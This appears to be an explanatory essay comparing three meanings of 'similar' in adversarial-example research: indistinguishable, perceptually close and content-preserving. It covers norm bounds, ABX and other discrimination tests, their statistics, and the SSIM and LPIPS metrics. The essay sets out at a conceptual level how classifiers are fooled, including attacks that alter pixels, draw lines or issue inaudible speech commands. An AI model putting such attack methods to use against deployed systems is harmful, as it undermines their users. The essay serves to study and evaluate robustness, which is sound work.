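# What "similar" means in definitions of adversarial examples

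## Three things that "similar" can mean

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, an attacker slightly adjusts the pixels of a photograph that a model recognises correctly, and the model then gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Many papers' definitions also require the altered input to be "similar" to one the model handles correctly. Researchers have used that word in at least three senses: the two inputs may be so alike that nobody can tell them apart, they may look or sound much alike but differ noticeably, or they may simply depict or say the same thing.

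### Labels, perturbations and norms

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". An image input is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture and three (red, green and blue) for a colour picture, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write C(x) for the classifier's label and C*(x) for the correct label. The classifier is wrong when the two differ. In object recognition, the correct labels come from people. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, treats people as perhaps the best available approximation to the truth, but does not define the truth as what they perceive.

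Most attacks begin with an unmodified input x that the classifier gets right, the starting point. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is a list of n changes, and submits x′ = x + δ. Researchers commonly measure the size of δ with one of three norms:

- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries δᵢ that are not zero
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

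L0 counts the changes, regardless of their size. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs. L2 is straight-line distance. L-infinity is the size of the largest change. A norm bound, usually written ε (epsilon), is an upper limit on one of these quantities, so the attacker may choose any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If an attacker changes a grey image of four pixels from values of 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.20, 0.53, 0.46 and 0.90, the perturbation is δ = (0, 0.03, −0.04, 0). Its L0 norm is 2, its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its L-infinity norm is 0.04. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers tend to give L-infinity bounds as fractions of 255. This perturbation exceeds a bound of 8/255 (about 0.031) but is within a bound of 16/255 (about 0.063).

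These formulas don't take the viewer into account. Carlini and Wagner define an adversarial example as a "similar" input and define "similar" precisely as close under a distance metric, but they concede that no such metric perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it.

### The wording of 2013 and what became of it

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to search for the perturbation to an image that would most increase a network's prediction error. The network misclassified the perturbed images, and so did a second network trained on different data. The online abstract describes the change as "a certain imperceptible perturbation". The abstract in the paper itself uses "hardly perceptible", which is a weaker claim because it allows that a viewer might notice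 the change.

The body of the paper explains why the result was surprising. A good network was expected to be stable under small perturbations because a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". The original account therefore includes numerical size, visibility and content. There was little reason to separate the three, because they go together in the cases the paper describes. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) referred to "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which mentions only size. By 2018 Goodfellow, who says he coined the term "adversarial examples", had come to prefer a definition with no similarity condition.

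Recent papers still conflate the three ideas. The introduction to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes inputs that look to the human eye like "two identical pictures", and the next sentence, which begins "Mathematically speaking", presents a small norm as if it meant the same thing. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) studied a network for detecting faint objects in X-ray scans. They note that many applications require the perturbation to be imperceptible to people, and express this as h(x) = h(x′), where h is the answer a person would give about whether an object is present and where. But a person could see heavy speckle all over a scan and still give the same answer, so the formula can hold even when the perturbation is perceptible.

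### Three definitions

Two inputs are *indistinguishable* when a stated observer cannot tell them apart in a stated test under stated conditions. The natural evidence is a discrimination test, such as an ABX test, in which a person is given A, B and X and must say whether X is A or B. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) require changes that a human cannot detect at all, though they also allow a graded version based on the probability of telling the two inputs apart. They point out that the result depends on how long the observer may look and whether the observer is trying to find a difference.

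For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts decided by majority vote which noise levels were "imperceivable", and chose 16/255 for one L-infinity attack. In the user study of *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers who saw face photographs side by side performed at chance at 4/255 but picked out the altered one in 60.8% of judgements at 8/255. The two results are compatible because the pictures, the observers and the question all differed, so "imperceptible at 16/255" is incomplete without those details.

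Two inputs are *perceptually close* when people judge them to be very alike, even if they can notice the difference. Closeness is a matter of degree, so anyone who uses this sense has to choose a threshold. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) formally defines an adversarial example as a misclassified input within a fixed perceptual distance of the original input. Nobody can efficiently compute the true perceptual distance, so the paper approximates it with a perceptual metric that compares the internal activations the two images produce in a neural network.

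A change is *content-preserving* if the input still depicts or says the same thing, as far as the task requires, however visible the change is. Under Gilmer and colleagues' version of this rule, an attacker may alter a picture of a particular person in any way, as long as it clearly still shows that person. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) uses a closely related notion, "task-perceptual similarity", for a program that steers a car from camera images. Fog alters the whole picture, but a human driver would turn the wheel by the same amount, so the foggy image counts as similar for that task.

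The words "so far as the task requires" are necessary because whether a change preserves an image's content depends on the task. If a photograph of an arrow is turned upside down, it still shows an arrow, but the arrow points the other way. The change therefore preserves the content for the task of detecting arrows but not for the task of identifying their direction.

### One cat, four comparisons

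Suppose a classifier correctly labels a colour photograph "cat", and compare that photograph with four others.

(a) The first is a copy in which every colour value is raised or lowered by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file allows. Carlini and Wagner fooled a well-known image classifier, Inception v3, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, and they call such changes "impossible to detect visually". They only assert this, but Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed perturbed images to people, who almost always missed the most weakly altered ones. Under ordinary viewing, the original and the copy are similar in all three senses.

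(b) The second copy has visible grain, like a photograph taken in poor light, so anyone who compares the two can distinguish them. Most people would still call them very much alike, and the cat is still there. Redgrave and Czajka's subjects noticed stronger perturbations only some of the time, so the border with case (a) is not sharp.

(c) The third copy has a thick black line drawn across it, but its content is the same. Whether the pair is perceptually close depends on the threshold, because most of the picture is unchanged but the line is the first thing a viewer would mention. The pair does not meet a strict reading of "alike to a high degree". The norms again give conflicting results. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a line ten pixels wide and 224 long alters 2,240 pixels, while the change in case (a) alters all 50,176. The line is therefore a much smaller perturbation than the change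 in (a) under L0, but more than a hundred times larger under L-infinity if it crosses fur of medium brightness.

(d) The last is another photograph of the same cat, asleep on a different chair. The two pictures are easy to tell apart and not close as images. They share their content if the task is to name the animal or identify the individual cat, but not if the task is to say whether the cat is awake. Strictly, this content has not been *preserved*, because the photographer did not make the second picture from the first.

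| Compared with the original | Indistinguishable | Perceptually close | Same content (task: name the animal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 1/255 per value | yes, in ordinary viewing | yes | yes |
| (b) visible grain | no | yes | yes |
| (c) thick line | no | doubtful | yes |
| (d) another photograph | no | no | yes |

### Which meaning implies which

The three meanings only partly nest, although the table may give the impression that every indistinguishable pair is close and every close pair shares content.

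Indistinguishable inputs are close almost by definition, as long as viewing conditions stay the same. They are also normally assumed to share their content, since people who cannot tell two pictures apart have no visible reason to call one a cat and the other a dog. That inference works only if the correct label depends on what people can see, which is not true of every task. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested programs that detect AI-generated images. The correct label in that task depends on where a picture came from, which people cannot reliably tell by looking. A photograph and a perfect synthetic copy of it would be indistinguishable but have different correct labels.

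Sharing content does not imply being close. Case (d) has the same content as the original but is not close to it, and the same is true of two images of the same road, one in sunshine and one in thick fog.

Images that are close to each other may not have the same content. Machiraju and Balasubramanian write that visual similarity "generally guarantees" similarity for the task. They are right to say "generally", because the guarantee fails whenever one small detail decides the class. A handwritten 4 becomes a 9 when a short stroke closes the top. Goodfellow measured distances between images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair of different digits under L2 was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart, whereas a 4 and a noisy copy of the same 4 were 4.8 apart. The nearer of two images can therefore be the one with the wrong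 content, although L2 does not directly measure how similar the digits look.

Balli and colleagues' scans are a harder case because the deciding detail is faint as well as small. The task is to tell whether a plastic test object contains a low-contrast insert, sometimes only 3 millimetres across. Two scans that differed only in that spot would look nearly the same but have opposite correct answers. Similarly, in text, "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" have opposite meanings but differ by one short word.

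### What depends on the choice

The definition of "similar" determines what an attacker may do. If "similar" means indistinguishable, only case (a) is a legitimate attack on the cat classifier. If it means perceptually close, the grain is also allowed, and if it means content-preserving, the line is allowed too. The definition can exclude attacks that work. Carlini and Wagner mention sounds that a speech recogniser recognises as speech but people do not, which could give commands to a phone without its owner's knowledge. They say in a footnote that these are strictly not adversarial examples, because they are not similar to the original input.

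A defence has to withstand whatever the definition allows. One built against small changes to every pixel may give no protection against a line drawn across the image. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using what was then the best defence against perturbations with a bounded L-infinity norm. They drew lines across the digits at random angles, without trying to make them subtle or using any knowledge of the model's internals. Half the time, they found an error within about six tries. The defence's designers had never claimed it would withstand lines, so it had not failed at its own task.

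Each meaning also needs different evidence. A claim that two inputs are indistinguishable needs a discrimination test, with the observers and conditions stated. A claim that they are close needs graded judgements of likeness, or a perceptual metric checked against such judgements. Not all ratings measure closeness. Participants in *SCOOTER* (2025) rated images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", which measures how tampered-with an image looks rather than how close it is to its original. For a claim about content, researchers need to ask people the task's own question about the altered input, whether or not those people notice the alteration.

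## The view that similar means impossible to tell apart

An experiment can refute the claim that an adversarial example is indistinguishable from the original image. If an observer reliably picks out the altered image under the stated conditions, the claim is false. The other two meanings of "similar" leave more room for dispute. Two researchers can agree about everything a viewer noticed and still disagree about whether the images are close enough, or whether a photograph with a line across it is still the same picture for a given purpose.

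Observers also don't need to know what the images depict, because they only have to say which is which. The experimenter doesn't need to decide which features matter either, so the same procedure works for a picture of a cat, an X-ray scan or a texture that has no name.

The strongest argument for this view is that it lets us identify when a classifier departs from human perception, even if nobody knows the correct label. If people cannot tell x from x′ by looking, they will give any label based on appearance equally often to both. A classifier that calls x "cat" and x′ "toaster" has therefore responded to something people do not perceive. Concluding that the classifier has also made a *mistake* requires assuming that the correct label depends on what people can see, which is not so for programs that detect AI-generated images. Also, if a chain of unnoticeable changes can lead from one class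 to another, even a perfect classifier must label two neighbouring images in the chain differently.

### How an ABX test works

W. A. Munson and Mark Gardner of Bell Labs described the ABX test in 1950, in *Standardizing Auditory Tests*. A listener heard three sounds, A, B and X, and said whether X was more like A or more like B. To find the faintest signal a person could hear, they made A silent, put the signal in B and made X the same as one or the other. Later versions ask which of the two X *is*. The original question can also be used to judge likeness, because it makes sense even if X is a third sound. The later question assumes that X is a copy of A or B, so every answer is right or wrong.

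For an adversarial image, a modern ABX test would go as follows:

1. The experimenter shows the observer the original photograph as A and the altered copy as B.
2. A random number generator makes X a copy of A or of B, with equal probability. In a double-blind test, neither the observer nor the person running the session knows which.
3. The observer looks at all three, going back and forth as often as the rules allow, and must answer "A" or "B". "I can't tell" is not an option.
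4. The program records whether the answer was right, chooses a new X at random and repeats the trial.
5. After a number of trials fixed in advance, the experimenter compares the score with what guessing would produce.

The forced answer in step 3 makes the test sensitive. People with only a faint impression of a difference might say they see none, but if they have to choose, the impression will push their score above one half.

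The equipment must not reveal the answer. David Clark, a founder of the company that built an ABX device in 1977, described an early problem. Switching from A to B caused a short delay while a relay moved, but switching from A to X caused one only if X was B. A listener could identify X from the pause alone. The designers fixed this by inserting the same 50-millisecond gap at every switch. An image viewer that took slightly longer to open the altered file would have the same fault.

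### Other ways of asking

Researchers also use several relatives of the ABX test, which differ in what the observer sees and what the observer has to know.

| Test | What the observer sees | Question | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABX | A and B, labelled, and X | Which one is X? | 1 in 2 |
| Side by side | the original and the altered copy, unlabelled | Which is the altered one? | 1 in 2 |
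| Triangle | three images, two of them identical | Which is the odd one out? | 1 in 3 |
| Same–different | two images, identical or not | Are they the same? | depends on the observer's habits |
| Single-stimulus | one image | Is it altered? | depends on the observer's habits |

*Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) calls tests like the side-by-side test directional, because the observer must know what kind of difference to look for. Someone who had never seen an adversarial perturbation might see that two photographs differ but not know which is the original. A high score therefore shows that people can tell the images apart, but a score near one half may only show that they don't know what tampering looks like. The ABX and triangle tests avoid this problem because any perceived difference is enough to answer correctly.

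The difficulty in same–different tests is response bias, a tendency to prefer one answer whatever the stimulus. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2024), a preprint on food testing, gives a worked example in which observers call 79 of 100 different pairs "different", but also 73 of 100 identical pairs. The first figure alone would overstate how well they detect differences, so the experimenter has to include identical pairs and compare the two rates. Single-stimulus tests likewise need unaltered images mixed in with the altered ones.

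### What twenty trials can show

Suppose an observer completes 20 ABX trials. Someone who guesses every time has a probability of ½ of being right on each one, so the probability of at least 15 correct answers is

P(at least 15) = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.021,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 answers are right. For at least 14 correct answers the probability is 0.058. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if guessing would produce one at least as good no more than 5% of the time, so 15 is the lowest significant score.

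An observer who can sometimes see the difference might answer 60% of trials correctly in the long run. Replacing ½ with 0.6 in the calculation gives a probability of about 0.13 of reaching 15, so this observer fails the test about 87% of the time. A failed test therefore does not establish that two images are indistinguishable, because the experiment may have been too small to detect the difference.

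An accuracy of 60% can sound close to guessing, but there is another way to express it. Imagine that the observer notices the difference on a proportion d of trials, always answers those correctly, and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so

proportion correct = d + ½(1 − d).

Setting this to 0.6 gives d = 0.2, which means the observer notices the difference on one trial in five and guesses on the other four. The formula gives about 22% for the volunteers who picked out the altered face in 60.8% of side-by-side judgements. Christensen warns against taking the model literally, because real observers rarely see a difference either perfectly or not at all, but it shows how often observers can notice a difference even when their score is modest.

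Hi-fi enthusiasts have argued about this for decades, because failed ABX tests seemed to show that expensive equipment sounded no different from cheap equipment. Les Leventhal objected in the audio magazine Stereophile that small tests were biased against people who could hear slight differences. The table below gives his figures for 16 and 100 trials, along with the same calculation for 20.

| Observer's true accuracy | Notices the difference on | Passes with 16 trials (12 needed) | Passes with 20 trials (15 needed) | Passes with 100 trials (59 needed) |
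|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% of trials | 17% | 13% | 62% |
| 70% | 40% | 45% | 42% | 99% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | over 99% |
| 90% | 80% | 98% | 99% | over 99% |

The 60% observer is slightly less likely to pass with 20 trials than with 16. Scores are whole numbers, so the pass mark moves in jumps, and it is stricter at 20 trials. Christensen finds the same effect in larger experiments. In a triangle test for a difference of one particular size, 297 trials give an 80.2% chance of detecting it and 300 trials give 77.4%.

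A reply to Leventhal in Stereophile pointed out that 16 trials are enough when a listener is right about 90% of the time, and Leventhal's own figures support this. The dispute is therefore about slight differences. A claim of indistinguishability has to rule these out too, because if one viewer in five notices a difference, the image is not impossible to tell apart from its original. By Christensen's approximate formula, an 80% chance of detecting an observer who is right 60% of the time requires about 150 trials.

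### Sensitivity on a common scale

The percentage of correct answers depends on the test as well as on the observer, so results from different tests are hard to compare. Signal detection theory provides a common scale called d′ ("d-prime"). The theory treats each look at an image as a measurement with some random error, and d′ is the distance between the average readings for two stimuli, divided by the standard deviation of the readings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a balance whose readings for a 20-gram mass scatter around 20 grams with a standard deviation of 0.2 grams. Readings for a 20.2-gram mass would be centred one standard deviation higher, so d′ for the two masses would be 1. When d′ is 0, the readings contain no information about which stimulus is which.

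In a side-by-side test, the expected proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The √2 is there because the observer compares two readings that both contain error. A d′ of 1 gives 76% correct. In a duo-trio test, a close relative of ABX, the observer sees a labelled reference and must say which of two other images matches it. This is harder because the observer must judge which of two uncertain readings is nearer to a third. Bi and Kuesten show that a d′ of about 1 corresponds to only 58% correct in this test, and to 42% in a triangle test, where guessing gives 33%.

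These gaps can decide the outcome of an experiment. With 20 trials, an observer whose d′ is 1 gets at least 15 right about 66% of the time in a side-by-side test but only about 9% of the time in a duo-trio test. A score of 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36 in a side-by-side test and about 1.1 in a duo-trio test, so if a paper reports "60% correct" without naming the test, the sensitivity it implies could differ by a factor of roughly three.

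Bi and Kuesten emphasise that, in theory, d′ does not depend on the test used to estimate it. This requires the theory to be right about how observers reach their answers. Using d′ also does not make up for a lack of data. In Bi and Kuesten's duo-trio example, 58 of 100 answers are correct, and the resulting estimate of d′ is about 1, with a standard error of about a third.

### Equivalence tests

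In an ordinary discrimination test, the researcher assumes that the observer is guessing and checks whether the data contradict this. Weak data can't, so a small experiment favors a researcher who hopes to find no difference. An equivalence test, which Christensen calls a similarity test, reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest ability to detect the difference that would matter, and assumes that the observer has at least that much ability unless the score is low enough to reject the assumption.

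Christensen's example has 100 trials and sets the margin at noticing the difference on one trial in three, which means being right on two thirds of trials. An observer exactly at the margin would score 58 or less only 4.2% of the time, so a score that low supports the claim that the observer's true ability is below the margin. An observer who is only guessing would score 58 or less 95.6% of the time. An observer who notices the difference on one trial in five is also below the margin, but would score that low only 37.7% of the time, a power Christensen calls "horrible".

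For 20 trials, the same calculation gives a pass mark of at most 9 correct. A pure guesser would score that low only 41% of the time, so an experiment of that size is nearly useless for showing equivalence at this margin. The ordinary test would count 14 out of 20 as "no significant difference", even though that score is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an observer who is right 88% of the time.

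The margin can never be zero, because no finite number of trials can rule out an observer who notices the difference once in ten thousand looks. An experiment can at most support the claim that people notice the difference less often than some chosen rate. The choice of margin therefore matters a great deal. To illustrate the procedure, Bi and Kuesten test a d′ of 2.49 against a margin of 3 and find significant equivalence. But a d′ of 2.49 corresponds to about 96% correct in a side-by-side test, and the same data also show a highly significant *difference*. Both results can hold because the images (or foods) differ by less than the margin. A reader who saw only the word "equivalent" could wrongly conclude that people can't tell them apart.

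### Who is looking, and how

Even a large, well-analysed experiment measures only particular people in a particular setting. Leventhal, for example, defines a listener's true accuracy as the long-run score under the conditions of the study, even if those conditions make differences hard to hear.

Whether an observer can tell two images apart depends most obviously on viewing time and the display. Someone who glimpses two photographs on a phone may miss a difference that they would see if they had a minute and a large monitor. How easily the observer can switch between the images also matters. In listening tests, people compare sounds from short-term memory, which lasts only a few seconds, so good equipment lets them pick out a brief passage and replay it immediately. An observer with software that subtracts one image from the other could tell any two files apart unless they were identical.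 "Indistinguishable" would then mean "the same", so a useful definition has to limit the observer's tools.

Training can also affect whether people can tell two images apart. In sensitive tests of audio compression, engineers let listeners study the artefacts beforehand and encourage them to discuss what they hear in small groups. A comparable test of adversarial images would teach people what perturbations tend to look like and where to find them. Testing untrained observers is appropriate if the claim is about ordinary users, but it cannot show that nobody can see the change.

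Motivation has a similar effect. Suppose an observer who pays attention notices the difference on 40% of trials and guesses on the rest, for a score of 70%. If boredom leads this observer to answer half the trials at random, they notice the difference on only 20% of trials and score 60%. In a 20-trial test, their chance of a significant result falls from 42% to 13%. Inattentive observers therefore make an attack look better hidden than it is. Experimenters can guard against this by including some trials with an obvious difference, which anyone who is trying will get right.

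Fatigue limits how many trials a person can do in one session. The maker of one ABX device recommended between 10 and 25, far fewer than the 150 or so needed to detect slight ability. Researchers can spread the trials over several sessions or pool many people's answers, but pooling can hide one person's ability. If ten people complete 20 trials each, and nine of them guess while the tenth is always right, the expected total is 110 out of 200, short of the 113 needed for significance. The pooled result would probably show no significant ability to see the difference, even though one participant scored 20 out of 20, which a guesser would do less than once in a million attempts. Christensen notes that the standard similarity test measures the population's average ability, not each individual's. To support "nobody can tell", researchers have to report results person by person, and even then they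 have only tested the people who took part.

### Without the original

In all the comparative tests, the observer has access to the original image, but outside the laboratory people often don't. A moderator checking an uploaded photograph sees only that photograph and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. The relevant property is then that the image does not look tampered with, which is different from being indistinguishable from the original.

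An altered image can look unedited without being impossible to tell apart from the original, and vice versa. If an attacker makes the colours of a holiday photograph slightly warmer, anyone with both versions can tell them apart, yet the altered one looks like a normal holiday photograph. An adversarial copy of a clumsy collage with visible cut marks could be impossible to tell apart from the original, but both would still look doctored.

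An ABX or triangle test measures whether people can tell an altered image from its original. To find out whether the image looks tampered with, researchers need a single-stimulus test, in which they mix altered images with genuine ones and observers judge each on its own. Observers then compare each image with their own idea of what ordinary images look like, so familiarity with the type of image matters more than sharp eyesight. A radiologist, for example, may notice something odd in a scan that looks normal to other people. Passing one kind of test is no evidence that an image would pass the other, although papers commonly use "imperceptible" for both.

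### A formal definition and its missing observer

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a preprint that surveys attacks on image classifiers, try to make indistinguishability precise with an idea from cryptography. A distinguisher is a procedure D that takes an input and returns 1 if it judges the input to be adversarial and 0 if it judges it to be benign. Let A be the set of all adversarial examples and B the set of all benign inputs, with n inputs in the two sets together. They define

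ζ(n) = | P(D(x) = 1 for x drawn from A) − P(D(x) = 1 for x drawn from B) |,

and call an input indistinguishable if ζ(n) = 0, which means that D raises the alarm equally often for both sets. If D flags 5% of adversarial inputs and 3% of benign ones, then ζ is 0.02 and the condition fails.

They concede that exact equality is too strict in practice and offer it as a target. For practical use they define a weaker property, *stealth*, which requires ζ(n) to shrink at least as fast as some constant multiple of log(n)/n as n grows. This is hard to apply to a real experiment because it restricts how ζ behaves as the sets grow, whereas a study with people measures one value for one collection of images. With a large enough constant, any single value is acceptable. If the constant is fixed at 1, ζ for a million images can be at most about 0.000014, a difference in alarm rates that no panel of human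 observers could measure.

The formula also averages over all adversarial examples. One easily spotted image among thousands of subtle ones would barely change ζ, so the definition describes an attack's output as a whole better than it describes any single input.

D receives an image without its original, so the definition concerns whether an input looks adversarial, not whether people can tell it from the original. Fenaux and Kerschbaum partly address this with a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker generates candidates and checks each with a procedure D′, which has access to the original. The attacker then submits one candidate to the defender, who applies D to that image alone. Fenaux and Kerschbaum set D′ equal to D by default, which blurs the distinction again. In their worked example, D is a norm bound, but computing the distance between an altered image and its original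 requires both images.

The definition depends mostly on the choice of D. Cryptographers usually require that *no* efficient procedure can tell two things apart, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum require only that one particular D cannot, and D varies with the situation. D must be "human-like", meaning that its capabilities match those of a person or of any real-world system that people have built, and they count existing norms and similarity scores as approximations to such a distinguisher. This category includes an inattentive volunteer, a trained analyst with a magnifying tool and a one-line formula, which would produce very different results on the same image. In the worked example, the formula allows changes of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits, or about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, and they still classify the attack as one with indistinguishable perturbations.

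Even if D is a particular person, ζ depends on that person's caution as well as their sensitivity. Suppose an observer's d′ for adversarial and benign images is 1. If the observer raises the alarm whenever a reading is past the midpoint between the two averages, the alarm rates are 69% for adversarial images and 31% for benign ones, so ζ is 0.38. If the same observer wants to avoid false alarms and raises the alarm only when a reading is at least three standard deviations above the benign average, the rates fall to about 2.3% and 0.1%, and ζ is 0.02. If an observer never raises the alarm, ζ is exactly 0, and every adversarial example, however crude, meets the strict definition.

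## The view that similar means close in appearance

Once a difference is plain to see, a discrimination test can't show how large it is. With enough time and a good monitor, people would pick out a grainy copy of a cat photograph on every trial, and they would do the same with a copy that had paint thrown over it. Yet almost everyone would say that the grainy copy looks more like the original. A definition based on closeness lets a researcher count the grainy copy as similar and reject the paint-covered one.

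A numerical measure of similarity is also more practical than human judgement, because an attack program compares many candidate images with the original, and many defences run such an attack throughout training. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. They went through the set 100 times with 10 attack steps per image, which makes up to 50 million comparisons. At about three seconds each, a typical time for a human judgement of this kind, one person would need almost five years without a break. A person also couldn't tell the program how to adjust each of an image's 3,072 colour values to bring it closer to the original. A differentiable formula gives the direction for every value at once.

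Researchers therefore use perceptual metrics, which are formulas or trained networks that score how alike two images look to people. The two most common in this field are SSIM and LPIPS.

### SSIM: luminance, contrast and structure

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of image quality. They damaged a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each to give the same average squared pixel error. The five copies were therefore equally far from the original under L2, but they looked drastically different in quality. They argued that this happens because human vision is adapted to extract the structure of a scene, so a change in overall brightness matters less than the loss of edges and texture.

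SSIM compares two patches, x and y, in three respects and multiplies the results:

- luminance: l = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)
- contrast: c = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)
- structure: s = (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)
- SSIM(x, y) = l · c · s

μ is a patch's average brightness and σ is the standard deviation of its pixel values. The covariance σₓᵧ is positive if the pixels that are bright in one patch tend to be bright in the other. The constants prevent division by numbers near zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, C₁ is 0.0001, C₂ is 0.0009 and C₃ is half of C₂. Identical patches score 1, and the score can be negative if light and dark are reversed. The SSIM of two whole images is the average of the scores for small windows around each pixel.

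The four-pixel image from the first section shows how SSIM differs from a norm. Its values changed from 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.20, 0.53, 0.46 and 0.90. If we treat the four pixels as one window, SSIM is 0.995. If we add the same perturbation to four pixels that all have the value 0.50, SSIM falls to 0.52, although the norms are the same. The lower score fits everyday experience, since slight grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in fur.

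A high SSIM does not mean that the difference between two images is invisible. Wang and colleagues deliberately designed SSIM to measure closeness separately from visibility. The boat photograph with stretched contrast scored 0.917, although they say that its difference from the original is "easily discerned". The blurred copy scored 0.705. They consider this ranking a strength, because a viewer could recover nearly all of the original information from the high-contrast copy but not from the blurred one.

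They tested it on 344 compressed images that people had rated from "bad" to "excellent", and it predicted the ratings better than three rival measures did. But those images contained only two kinds of compression damage, and adversarial perturbations can look different.

### LPIPS: distances between network activations

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, took a different approach. A network that classifies images processes them in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the image. Zhang and colleagues found that two images tend to look alike to people if they produce similar activations. Their metric, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), works as follows:

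1. Feed both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, scale each image's list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each entry by a weight, and take the squared length of the result.
4. Average over positions and add up the layers.

In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷˡₕ𝓌 − ŷˡ₀ₕ𝓌)‖₂²,

where layer l has Hₗ × Wₗ positions, ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled activations for the two images, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose a layer has only two activations per position, and one image gives (3, 4) where the other gives (4, 3). The scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so with weights of 1 this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Unlike SSIM, LPIPS is a distance, so a lower value means a closer match.

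The network learns its activations from ordinary classification, and the human judgements set only the metric's weights. The metric has 1,472 of these weights when it uses VGG, one of the networks tested. Even with all the weights equal, it matched human judgements better than SSIM did.

### What people judged

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. For most of them, a participant saw a 64-by-64-pixel reference patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the reference. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, colour changes, compression and the artefacts of image-processing networks.

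A metric's score on each comparison was the share of people who agreed with its choice. If four of five people preferred the left patch, a metric that chose left scored 80%. People often disagreed, so a typical person would score only 73.9% by this method.

| Judge | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| L2 distance | 63.2% |
| Activations of AlexNet, equal weights | 68.9% |
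| Another person | 73.9% |

SSIM was meant to improve on L2 distance, but it did no better. Zhang and colleagues point out that its designers did not intend it for shifts and other geometric changes, which this collection contains.

The which-is-closer task measures which of two distorted patches looks closer to the reference. Participants have to choose one even when both differ obviously from the reference, so their choice doesn't show whether either patch could pass for the original. The choice also depends on what the participant pays attention to. For example, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, a question with no correct answer.

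For this reason they ran a second experiment, with a same–different task. Participants saw one patch for a second, a blank gap for a quarter of a second and another patch for a second, then said whether the two patches were the same. This task has a correct answer and measures discriminability. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) explains that three people judged each pair and tended to agree on "same" when the difference was below their detection threshold.

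Metrics that did well on one task also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93. Because that correlation compares the metrics' scores on the two tasks, it doesn't mean that closeness and discriminability are the same quantity. In the same–different task, Zhang and colleagues scored each metric on how well it ordered pairs from most to least confusable, which doesn't require a cut-off between visible and invisible.

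Some later metrics have been tested against only one kind of human judgment. *LipSim* (2023) uses NIGHT, a newer dataset in which people judged both which of two images was closer to a reference and whether two images were the same. NIGHT's creators had not released the same–different judgments, so *LipSim* evaluates only which image is closer.

### A perceptual bound in place of a norm bound

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi replaced the usual condition ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is LPIPS. The attacker may change the pixels by any amount, as long as the network activations that LPIPS compares stay close. This allows slight shifts and recolourings that a tight norm bound would exclude.

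Ideally, any two images whose distance is below the threshold would be indistinguishable, so the distance metric is a proxy for the first meaning of "similar".

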